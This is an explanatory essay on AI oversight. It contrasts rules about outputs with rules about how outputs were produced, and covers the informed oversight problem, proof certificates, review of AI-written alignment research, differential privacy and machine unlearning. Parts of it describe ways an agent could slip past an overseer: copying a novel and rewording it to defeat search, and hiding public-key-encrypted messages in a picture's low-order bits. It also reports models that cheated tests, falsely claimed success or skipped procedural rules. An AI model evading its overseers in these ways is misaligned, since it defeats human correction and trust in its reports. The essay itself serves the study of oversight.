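# Specifying AI behaviour by how outputs are produced or by what an overseer can observe

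## What is the difference between a rule about outputs and a rule about how they were produced?

An *output specification* is a rule that accepts or rejects an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output given only the input and the output. For example, it might require that an answer be correct or that code pass its tests. A *history specification* accepts or rejects an output according to its *production history*, meaning everything that led to it. It might require that the model did not copy an essay, or that the developer never trained it on a deleted medical record. The *overseer* is the person, institution or other AI system that applies the rule. Overseers can usually see the output, but much of its production history is hidden from them.

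Two students hand in essays that match word for word. One wrote hers alone over a weekend, and the other copied it. A rule about outputs, such as "the essay must answer the question and get its facts right", depends only on the text, so both essays pass or both fail. A rule about how the essay was produced, such as "the student wrote it herself", separates them, but the teacher can't apply it by reading the essays more closely. With both in hand, she can be fairly sure that somebody copied, but she can't tell who.

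Copyright law has long had a rule about how works are produced. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a work is "original" if its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity, even if it isn't new. The Court gave the example of two poets who compose identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are original. If one poet had copied the other, his poem would not be original, even though the text would be the same.

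### The two rules in symbols

An AI receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*. The production history *h* includes *x*, *y* and everything else that led to *y*. An output specification is a set *S* of acceptable pairs (*x*, *y*), and the overseer accepts when (*x*, *y*) is in *S*. A history specification is a set *A* of acceptable histories, and the overseer accepts when *h* is in *A*. Any output specification can be rewritten as a history specification by collecting all the histories that end in an acceptable pair. But a history specification that accepts one of the essays and rejects another can't be rewritten as an output specification, because the essays share the same (*x*, *y*) and *S* must accept or reject them together.

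The *observable output* of a history *h*, written *o*(*h*), is the part the overseer sees. For the teacher, *o*(*h*) is the essay, plus the drafts if she collects them.

Let *H* be the set of histories that could actually occur. An overseer can enforce *A* by observation alone exactly when

> no *h* in *A* and no *h*′ in *H* outside *A* satisfy *o*(*h*) = *o*(*h*′).

Suppose an acceptable history and an unacceptable one produce the same observation. The overseer has the same evidence in both cases, so she gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them. Now suppose no such pair exists. She can then accept an observation if some acceptable history would produce it and reject it otherwise. She will never err, because every other history that produces an accepted observation is also acceptable.

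Computer scientists who study runtime verification, the checking of programs while they run, use the same idea. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), each observer sees only some of the facts about each event, so two executions that differ only in the hidden facts look identical to that observer. *A Topological Framework for Finite Behavioural Observations and Verification* (2026) adds that an observer can conclusively accept that a property holds when every behaviour compatible with the observation satisfies it. An overseer who sees too little to settle every case may therefore still settle some.

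"Enforce" here means reaching the right verdict, but engineers often want more. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) cites an early definition by the computer scientist Schneider, under which a property is enforceable only if a monitor can detect a violation and prevent it by terminating the system. Someone who reads a log the next morning can reach a verdict on a payment but is too late to stop it.

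### What an overseer can do when histories look alike

The condition has three ingredients (*o*, *H* and *A*), and an overseer who fails it can change any of them.

Changing *o* means observing more. The teacher can ask for drafts. Rural Telephone, the directory publisher in the *Feist* case, instead planted fictitious listings in its white pages. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's rival directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's. A matching true listing didn't show copying, since anybody who asked the subscriber would have printed the same name and number. But four of the 1,309 were Rural's inventions, which could hardly have come from anywhere but Rural's directory. The absence of planted entries wouldn't rule out copying, because a publisher who copied might have missed them by chance.

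Observing more can also mean looking at many outputs. The working paper *AI Integrity* (Lee, 2026) argues that checks on outputs cannot distinguish a system that reasoned coherently to the right answer from one that matched surface patterns. That is correct for a single answer, but the measurement Lee proposes also relies on outputs, in the form of forced choices across systematically varied scenarios. Varied questions can expose a pattern-matcher that one question would miss, although they would not show which student copied.

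Changing *H* means restricting how anyone can produce an output, so that the unacceptable histories no longer occur. Schools do this with supervised exam halls. An evaluator of coding systems can do it by deleting the later versions of a program from the test machine, so that no system can look up the repair it is supposed to write. *Informed oversight*, a page on the reference site Arbital, describes an overseer who wants a uniformly random string of bits but can't tell from the string whether it was chosen at random. One suggested remedy is to reward generating the string in a provably random way. According to the page, this probably doesn't generalise to very different problems. With any restriction, the overseer also has to know that it held.

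The remaining option is to change *A* and settle for a rule about outputs. The teacher grades the text and stops asking who wrote it. Sometimes this loses nothing that anyone cared about. Some American courts once required compilers of directories to gather the facts independently, even where copying would have produced the same result. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement on the ground that nobody owns facts, so it no longer mattered how a compiler obtained a bare name and number. But the teacher wanted to know who wrote the essay, and she gives that up if she grades only the text.

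### How a learned model comes to produce an output

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the behaviour down. If a bank's software blocks withdrawals above the balance, some line of code makes that comparison, and an auditor can find it. A *learned model* gets its behaviour from *parameters*, numbers fitted to data, and a large language model has billions of them. The code specifies how to combine those numbers with an input, mostly by multiplying and adding. The same code behaves differently with different parameters, so an auditor can learn very little about what the model will do by reading the code.

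Training sets the parameters, which typically start as random values. The developer shows the model some text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the true next token more probable. The developer repeats this over a huge amount of text.

*Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human raters, a program that runs tests, or a *reward model*, a second learned model that predicts how raters would judge the attempt. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) separates rewards that depend only on the final answer from rewards that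 also assess the steps towards it. Feedback on steps is called *process supervision*. Developers don't write down the resulting behaviour in either case. They choose the data, the scoring and the algorithm, then test the model to find out how it behaves.

A scorer can score only what it sees, so the reward depends on the observation *o*(*h*), and two histories that look the same earn the same reward. Suppose a designer wants cat pictures with no secret messages hidden in the pixels. Arbital points out that an overseer who cannot detect the messages has to score pictures the same with or without them, so the reward does nothing to discourage them. This is one form of the *informed oversight problem*, the difficulty of rewarding a system correctly when its overseer lacks information the system had while producing an output.

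After training, an operator runs the model by giving it a prompt. The computer calculates a probability for each possible next token, normally with the parameters held fixed. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The pick often involves chance, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Many models write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. In an *agent*, software also turns parts of the model's text into actions, such as a web search or a command to delete a file, and feeds the results back to the model.

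The production history of an output therefore has three layers.

*Training* covers the data, the scoring and the algorithm that fixed the parameters. The rule about the deleted medical record belongs here, and logs from the day of use can't show whether it was followed. A model's training history can also extend back to earlier models. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of web text whose builders had one language model rate documents for educational value, then used the ratings to train a classifier that selected documents for the collection. The first model's judgements are part of the history of every model trained on that collection.

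*Computation* is what the model's arithmetic did on a particular input. This includes which parts of the prompt affected the answer, and whether the model worked out a deceptive reply before giving an honest one. The chain of thought provides some evidence about this, though the quality of that evidence is disputed.

*Actions* are the steps taken outside the model before the result, such as opening pages, changing files, and asking or not asking permission. Software can log these without any theory of what goes on inside the model. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing agents, scores externally observable traces rather than private reasoning, because a written chain of thought may not match the model's actual reasoning.

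The layers can overlap. Yang and colleagues also describe test-time training, in which a system temporarily changes its parameters while working on one problem, so a little training happens during use.

### Where results and process blur

The two kinds of rule most often apply together to agents, because an agent may take hundreds of actions before it delivers anything. Yang and colleagues call a test environment outcome-based if it treats all successful runs alike, and process-based if it can score two successful runs differently. They class 19 of the 22 environments in their overview as outcome-based and three as process-based. They add that the boundary "is often blurred" in practice, because many outcome-based environments also impose step limits or penalise actions. By the definitions above, a step limit is a minimal history specification, because it can pass a run that takes 20 steps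 and fail one that reaches the same state in 200.

Fully process-based tests are rare because they are hard to build. A task usually has many valid solutions, so the evaluator cannot compare the steps taken against a single correct sequence. She has to define violations in a way that holds for all valid solutions, and then monitor the environment in enough detail to detect them.

Rules about outputs also affect the process to some extent, because bad steps tend to cause bad outputs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge other systems' work and rewarded them only for the final judgement, yet they also got better at locating the first faulty step. On agent tasks, the average gains for three models ran from 2.5 to 5.4 points, smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that judging a final answer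 in mathematics typically means checking each line, whereas an agent can fail by not taking an action, which leaves no clearly invalid step to find.

Some violations of procedural rules don't change the result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, earned a perfect score on a simulated customer-service test that checks the final database and the agent's final message. In 48 of them (83%), the agent broke at least one procedural rule. That figure probably overstates the danger. In 128 of 140 Claude runs, the agent broke a rule by sending text to the customer and calling a software tool in the same message, which often affects nobody. Skipping a mandatory tool is more serious because it risks a wrong calculation, but the run still passes if the final state happens to be right.

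### Does recording a step turn it into an output?

A sceptic can object that the whole distinction is relative, because a step in the agent's history becomes part of the output once it is logged and the overseer is given the log. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, illustrates how far this objection holds. In its banking task, the agent must file a dispute over a transaction. The outcome checker checks whether the details in the resulting record match the customer's facts, while a separate process grader checks whether the agent gave the required disclosures before filing. An overseer can distinguish an agent that gave the disclosures from one that skipped them if *o*(*h*) includes the conversation, but not if *o*(*h*) is the bank's record alone.

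So the sceptic is right that where the line falls depends on *o*. But for any given *o*, it is a fact whether an acceptable history and an unacceptable one can produce the same observation. Somebody chooses *o* by deciding what to record, usually before anything has gone wrong, and nobody can later log a step that went unrecorded.

Recording more is not enough either. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026), on agents that work through typed commands, found that similar signals in a log mean different things depending on what the task authorised. Deleting a directory may be sabotage or part of the task, so the log has to include the permissions as well as the command. Log entries are also produced by some process, so a requirement that the log be accurate is itself a rule about how something was produced. And an overseer can see the steps without judging them. In the formal definitions of *The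 Critical Horizon* (2026), a learner under outcome supervision sees every intermediate state but gets no label saying which steps were correct.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators need to check more than final results, because two runs can produce identical outputs and still differ in ways that matter. For example, an agent may have fixed a bug because it understood the program, or because it found the finished fix in the project's version history. They answer the objection that "a win is a win" by arguing that a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a fix copied from the version history predicts little about a project where no fix exists yet.

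The reply is partly persuasive, but it treats history as evidence about future outputs, and better output tests can sometimes supply the same evidence. Kirgis and colleagues' own case study supports both points. They read logs from an airline customer-service benchmark and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. With those tasks excluded, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Reading the logs revealed a faulty output specification, but the remedy was a better output specification.

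Their case is stronger for an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly. Its output on that occasion is identical to that of an agent that never considered deception, so improving the marking scheme cannot separate the two. The bank's disclosures are different because the customer was entitled to hear them before the agent filed the dispute, whatever their absence might predict about the agent's later work. A flawless record of the dispute does not show that she heard them.

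## When is the output alone enough to judge by?

An overseer can have all the evidence she needs and still be unable to use it. The condition in the previous section covered only whether an observation determines the verdict, not how much work it takes to reach that verdict. A teacher with an essay and access to a library of ten million books could find out whether the essay matches one of them, but reading them all would take many lifetimes.

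Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the informed oversight problem in a 2016 blog post. An agent A receives a task *x* and outputs *y*. An overseer B gives *y* a score, B(*y*), and training changes A to earn higher scores. The output's true value is U(*y*). The designers hope that an agent trained to maximise B(*y*) will also do its best on U(*y*).

### Why a cleverer overseer is not enough

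B may make mistakes when it judges an output *y*, but A must not be able to predict them. Arbital states this requirement formally as B(*y*) being an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to A. If B knew everything that A knew about *y*, A could never pick an output that it expected B to overrate. An obvious precaution is therefore to make B more capable than A, as a professor is more capable than the students she marks. This doesn't guarantee that B meets the requirement, because A may have thoughts while choosing *y* that B never has.

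Taylor (2016) gives a version of Christiano's plagiarism case in which a system learns to write novels from a large collection of existing ones. By most measures the system is less intelligent than its human judge, but it can copy a novel and reword it just enough to defeat a text search. The judge would recognise the copy if she saw the two books side by side, but she lacks the system's information about which book it copied.

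Suppose an original novel is worth 1 and a copied one −1. The judge doesn't find the copied novel's source, so she gives both a 1. Her scores may have been right on average for earlier systems, which wrote their own novels. But this system can predict her error and get the same 1 with far less work by copying.

Intelligence helps B even less with the cat pictures from the previous section. In Taylor's version, a third system, C, receives the hidden messages. A encrypts each message with C's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but not to decrypt, and hides the result in the lowest-order bits of the picture. Those bits would be random in a picture with no message. Neither A nor B has C's private key, so B sees random-looking bits whether or not the picture contains a message.

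Arbital also has a milder case, a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. A solves the whole puzzle but gives B only some of the squares, and B has to judge whether they belong to a complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but B's solution will probably differ from A's squares even if A's squares are correct.

A could show that a partial Sudoku is good by handing over the rest of the grid. The pictures are harder because, as a comment on Arbital's page explains, a short proof can show only that a picture is bad, so an honest A has no short proof to offer that its picture is good.

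### Counting the cost of a check

Christiano's post also contains a toy model that measures effort by counting queries to an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Here is a small version modelled on the plagiarism case. The task *x* is a string of 10 bits, and A must output a long string *y*. The oracle accepts two kinds of query:

- *Test y* reports whether *y* suits the task. A string chosen without help passes with probability 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024.
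- *Copy z*, where *z* is any string of 80 bits, returns a ready-made *y* that is certain to pass.

The overseer wants a string that passes and isn't one of the ready-made ones.

If the oracle behaves randomly, an honest A can only test one string after another, which takes 1,024 queries on average. A cheating A makes one Copy query. B can confirm with a single query that *y* passes, but to rule out a copy it may have to try all 2<sup>80</sup> values of *z*. At a billion queries a second, that would take about 38 million years. At that rate, B could do the honest task itself in about a millionth of a second and still be unable to judge A's answer. If B can see A's queries, it can spot the Copy query immediately.

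Strictly speaking, the overseer's requirement is an output specification, because whether *y* is ready-made depends only on *y* and the oracle. But the overseer can't practically enforce it without looking at the history of *y*.

2<sup>80</sup> is a worst case because it assumes that the oracle has no pattern to exploit. Real libraries have catalogues, and software can quickly compare a text with millions of others. The model shows that B's advantage in ability can be irrelevant, but not how often this happens in practice.

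### Giving the overseer what the agent knows

One remedy Christiano considered is to build A so that B can understand its internal workings. The objection on Arbital is that B would then need to know something about A's mental architecture, and a general solution shouldn't depend on that. Gradient descent selects parameters that score well, whether or not anyone can read them. Taylor mentions systems that are transparent by construction, such as short lists of rules for medical predictions, but a developer who allowed only those would give up most of what large learned models can do. A chain of thought makes some of a model's work readable, to the extent that it is accurate.

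Another remedy is to train a second model to explain A's computation to B. But B can reward the explainer only for what B can check. If the explainer leaves out the copied novel, its explanation looks to B like a true account of how A wrote an original one, so B has the same problem overseeing the explainer as it had overseeing A. B could plant some copies and train the explainer to report them, but the explainer may not also report the copies that B doesn't know about.

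A could also write the report itself. In the plagiarism case, Taylor suggests, this might be a list of the works that the story refers to or copies from. Training would then maximise B + λ·Info, where B is the overseer's score after reading the report, Info measures how informative the report is, and λ is the weight on informativeness. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, locates the difficulty in cases where a good explanation lowers the overseer's score. Some illustrative numbers show how bad the conflict is:

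| What A does | B | Info | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original novel, with nothing to confess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies a novel and keeps quiet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies a novel and confesses | −1 | 1 | λ − 1 |

No value of λ gives the designer what she wants. Confessing to plagiarism earns A more than keeping quiet only if λ is greater than 2, but then it also earns more than writing an original novel. With λ = 3, for example, the confessed copy earns 2 and the original earns 1, so A does best by plagiarising in order to have something to confess. With λ below 2, A does as well by copying in silence as by writing. The designer could give the same reward for a true report that A copied nothing, but she would have to know that the report was true.

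Taylor raises the separate problem of what form reports should take. A list of literary works would expose plagiarism, but not a hidden message or some other offence that nobody thought of when designing the report.

### Rare checks with large penalties

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, accepts that B will usually miss the copy and raises the penalty to compensate. He takes the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. In the plagiarism case, B picks some books at random and compares them with the essay. Let *p* be the probability that this check exposes a given copy. If ordinary scores never exceed 1, a penalty of 1/*p* is enough, because a copier can expect at most

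> (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × (1/*p*) = −*p*,

which is worse than the 0 it would get for a harmless output of no value. With a million books and one comparison, *p* is one in a million and the penalty is a million points. B doesn't need to know *p* exactly. If B has a lower bound, the penalty comes out larger than necessary and still deters.

The arithmetic works if the agent understands the scheme, which Saunders states as an assumption. A reinforcement learner normally learns about penalties by incurring them. A system that copied every time would copy a million novels, on average, before its first penalty, and until then all its experience would favour copying. The variance of the rewards is also large, about 1/*p*, so estimating the average reward for copying to within 0.1 takes roughly 100 million attempts. In the oracle model, where B tries one random *z* per output, the system would in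 effect never be penalised.

B could speed this up by planting copies and penalising A for them. But A might learn only that those ways of copying are dangerous. B would have to think of each kind of copying in advance, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

Saunders points out other difficulties himself. An agent that isn't sure what the library contains will avoid popular subjects. It would rather analyse an obscure blog post than Shakespeare, since an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble some existing book by accident. The agent also has a reason to prefer outputs in which any faults would be hard to find. The scheme also depends on a set of possible hints that always includes one that would expose the offence. For plagiarism, that set is the library. For offences in general, Saunders considers using every string up to some large length, but notes that some might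 persuade B that harmless outputs are forbidden.

B could raise *p* by recording which books A opened, or by inspecting A's memory at random points, which Saunders also suggests. These checks are more promising than random reading, but both check the history, and B would still have to understand what it found in A's memory.

### Outputs that come with a certificate

A *certificate* is extra material that comes with an output and lets a checker confirm the output without trusting its producer. The rest of the Sudoku grid is a certificate for the squares A handed over.

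Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and includes the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. A checker can confirm that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger. This proves the answer correct whether the program used Euclid's method, guessed, or copied it from somewhere.

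Computer scientists call a program that supplies such evidence with every answer a *certifying algorithm*. A bug may stop the program from producing a valid certificate, but a wrong answer can't pass if the checker is correct. This also removes the incentive problem for the property being checked, because A can't earn the reward for a greatest common divisor without supplying one.

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to software from untrusted suppliers and called it *proof-carrying code*. The supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the receiver's safety policy, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The receiver checks the proof before running the program. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. But a program can obey a policy about memory and still miscalculate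 people's pay, so the receiver has to choose a policy that covers what she cares about.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, can be used to compare trusting a producer with checking its products. Engineers can prove once that a compiler's output will behave as the source code requires for every program it translates. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of this kind. Anyone who relies on that proof accepts machine code because of where it came from, and so has to know that CompCert produced it.

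The alternative to verifying the compiler is *translation validation*, in which engineers check each piece of machine code against its source. It then doesn't matter whether a compiler, a colleague or an AI system wrote the machine code. But somebody has to run the check for every compilation, and it will sometimes reject a correct translation, because no procedure can decide for all pairs of programs whether they behave alike. CompCert combines the two methods. When it assigns variables to the processor's registers, an unverified routine proposes the assignment and a verified checker accepts or rejects it.

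With a large learned model, engineers can usually only check individual outputs. Nobody knows how to prove that a model with billions of fitted parameters will translate every program correctly, but a validator can check each of its translations the same way it would check any other.

### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) announced a set of results from an unreleased model. The set contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. OpenAI also supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a mathematical argument.

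Lean's kernel, a small program at its centre, checks each step of such a proof against fixed logical rules, so whoever runs it doesn't have to trust the model or OpenAI. A reader doesn't have to be a mathematician to see the value of this. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company's blog post about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs, says the company isn't qualified to assess the results and discusses only how they are guaranteed.

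OpenAI's earlier releases show the difference certificates make. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. At least five attempts were probably correct, but experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported. In August, the company released ten results from its Astra model, all with Lean certificates, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. The October set is far larger, but only some of its results have Lean certificates. OpenAI concedes that some of the others could contain errors, and readers have to rely on expert review for those without certificates, as they did in February.

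The number of problems the model failed to solve also matters more for the manuscripts whose proofs a proof assistant's kernel has not checked. A proof that the kernel accepts is valid however many other attempts failed. OpenAI published the results that it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Without a kernel check, this kind of selection can let errors through, because a subtly wrong proof is more likely to be selected than an obviously wrong one.

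Even a Lean proof doesn't establish that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose mathematicians want to know whether an equation has a solution in positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if the person writing the formal statement forgets to exclude it, the model may prove the statement by setting every unknown to zero. The kernel will correctly accept this proof, even though it doesn't answer the original question. *Formal Conjectures*, a public library of problems stated in Lean, invites contributors to fix such "misformalisations". Someone who knows both the subject and Lean has to compare the formal statement with the original question. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, although the definitions behind a short statement can be long.

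A valid proof also doesn't show who deserves credit. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but whether the model found something new depends on what others had already found and what the model drew on.

Mathematicians have also asked how AI results were produced. An advisory panel at the Institute for Advanced Study urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of computing power and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but International Business Times Australia noted that it did not publish the prompts. Checking a Lean proof doesn't require the prompts, but they matter to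 anyone who wants to know how much the model did unaided, because a prompt might contain the decisive idea.

### Reviewing AI-written alignment research

No kernel can check whether a safety test measures the right thing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute address this difficulty in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into making their successors safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

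Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about a more capable system. Training on human feedback teaches agents to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so, according to Bowkis and colleagues, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

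That is probably right, but it doesn't follow that the research gets worse. Take a batch of papers with 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Suppose that training then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones alone:

| | Errors in the drafts | Errors caught | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 obvious, 100 subtle | 100 | 10 obvious, 90 subtle |
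| After training | 10 obvious, 100 subtle | 19 | 1 obvious, 90 subtle |

The share of subtle errors among those left rises from 90% to 99%, as the argument predicts, but the total left falls from 100 to 91. The danger in this example is that the reviewers, who now find 19 errors instead of 100, might conclude that the research is five times better when it has hardly improved.

The research gets worse only if something adds subtle errors. Training would do this if reviewers scored an exaggerated finding above an honest "we couldn't tell", just as the judge's scores rewarded copying. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry.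 Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that AI-written alignment research could contain more errors after review than comparable human research.

The evidence from Bowkis and colleagues doesn't establish that it does. They cite reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will sometimes present failure as success. But evaluators caught these cases, and the tasks were ones that nobody could have completed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

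Two proposed experiments would provide better evidence. Researchers could give agents finished research projects whose results appeared too late to be in the training data, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known ones. Or one team could instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI help. To test the comparison with human research, the same reviewers would also need to examine human-written papers with known errors.

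The consequences of missing an error strengthen the case for caution. Physicists eventually gave up the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, because experiments and a better theory forced them to. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on the same correction. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

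Reviewers can also make errors when they combine papers that are each sound on their own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next system is safe but share an assumption about how AI behaviour works. If each paper independently has a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten instead depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is one in five.

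Dividing the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods for supervising AI work piece by piece, including debate between two AI systems, don't handle correlated answers satisfactorily. A reviewer who reads the papers one at a time may never notice that they share an assumption. A record showing that copies of one model designed all ten studies would give her a reason to look for it, though she would still have to judge whether the assumption was true.

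## Which requirements cannot be stated on outputs at all?

In the oracle model, an overseer with millions of years could have checked the string itself. Other requirements don't concern the output at all, so even an overseer with unlimited time and computing power couldn't tell from the output whether its producer had complied. Requirements about privacy, data deletion and copying are examples, and researchers have written formal definitions that show what else the overseer would need to know.

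### A survey with two coins

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. Few will admit it, so she asks each respondent to flip a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, the respondent answers truthfully. If it lands tails, he flips a second coin and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Statisticians call this *randomised response*.

A taxpayer who has cheated says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, because he does so whenever the first coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. An honest taxpayer says "yes" only if the first coin lands tails and the second lands heads, which has probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer, so it is some evidence of cheating, but anyone who gave one can attribute it to the coins.

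The researcher can still estimate the fraction *p* of people who have cheated. She should expect a share of 1/4 + *p*/2 to say "yes", so if 350 out of 1,000 do, her estimate of *p* is 20%.

*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, generalises this kind of protection. Let *M* be a mechanism, meaning a procedure that takes a dataset and releases something, usually with some randomness. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and every set *S* of possible releases,

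> Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. In the survey, one respondent's true answer is the record and his reply is the release. The largest ratio is 3/4 divided by 1/4, which is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

Suppose three people each hand the researcher a slip marked "yes". One followed the instructions, so his ε is ln 3. Another ignored the coins and told the truth, so her procedure has no finite ε, because she says "yes" with probability 1 if she has cheated and 0 if she hasn't. The last always writes "yes", so his ε is 0 and his slip reveals nothing about him. The slips are identical, so no rule about what is on them can separate the two private procedures from the one that isn't private.

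Even a film of the coin flips might not show whether someone followed the instructions. If the first coin lands heads, someone who follows the instructions tells the truth, and so does someone who flips the coins but ignores the result. They differ in what they would have done after tails. The overseer therefore has to know the procedure, which is part of the production history, and not only what happened on one run.

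An auditor could learn more from many outputs than from one by running a mechanism thousands of times on each of two neighbouring datasets and comparing the results. If "yes" came up in 90% of the runs on one and 10% on the other, the ratio of 9 would be strong evidence against a claim that ε is ln 3, which allows a ratio of at most 3. But testing can't establish that such a claim is true. A mechanism that publishes everybody's raw records once in a billion runs has no finite ε, yet it would pass almost any such test.

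An older privacy rule, *k-anonymity*, is an output specification because it depends only on the released table. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it, such as postcode, age band and sex, appears in at least *k* rows. Once somebody has decided which columns count as identifying, anyone can check the rule by counting rows, without knowing who made the table or how.

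*k*-anonymity is also a weaker protection than differential privacy. Suppose a table has exactly three rows for women in their thirties in one postcode, and all three women have diabetes. The group satisfies the rule for *k* = 3, but a neighbour who knows that Anna is one of the three learns her diagnosis. Differential privacy limits how much Anna's record can affect what the neighbour sees, whatever he already knows. A hospital that promises differential privacy has to let somebody examine its procedure, because nobody can tell from the table whether the hospital kept its promise.

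### Deleting a record from a trained model

People who let a developer train on their data may later withdraw permission, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give them a right to be forgotten. *Machine unlearning* means removing a record's influence from a model already trained on it.

*Exact unlearning* requires the developer to retrain the model from scratch, using the same training algorithm and the same dataset without the deleted record. This takes a lot of compute, but she can reduce it by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. Each deletion then requires her to retrain only the model whose part contained the record.

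In *approximate unlearning*, the developer adjusts the existing parameters until they are close to parameters that retraining could have produced. One method is to record how each batch of data changed the parameters during training, and later subtract the changes from batches that contained the deleted record.

The approximate definition concerns the finished parameters. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that no such definition can work. Their argument depends on how gradient descent uses data. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of records and calculates a *gradient* for each one, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change based on that record. It then moves the parameters according to the average gradient, and different batches can have the same average.

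Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, which starts at 0. The records are the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 6, and each training step moves *w* a tenth of the way towards the average of a batch of two. The developer trains for one step on 2 and 6, which average 4, so *w* becomes 0.4. The person who supplied the 6 then asks for its deletion. Training without the 6 could also have produced 0.4, because 3 and 5 average 4 too. By the approximate definition, the developer has unlearned the 6 without doing anything.

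Exact unlearning is a clear instruction, but someone must check that the developer followed it. The obvious evidence is a training log that lists the parameters at each step and the batch that produced the next ones. A verifier recomputes each step and accepts the log if her results fall within a small tolerance of the recorded ones. But a dishonest developer can keep the old model and replace the batch "2 and 6" in the log with "3 and 5", and every step will still pass this check.

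Researchers originally designed such logs to expose people who steal a finished model. A thief would have to invent a whole log, which is difficult, but a developer who wants to avoid retraining already has a genuine log and needs to change only the steps that used the record.

Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed tolerance, the probability that one dataset can substitute for another from the same source approaches 1 as the batch size grows. This is because the average gradient of a large batch is usually close to the average for all the data, so two large batches move the parameters by nearly the same amount.

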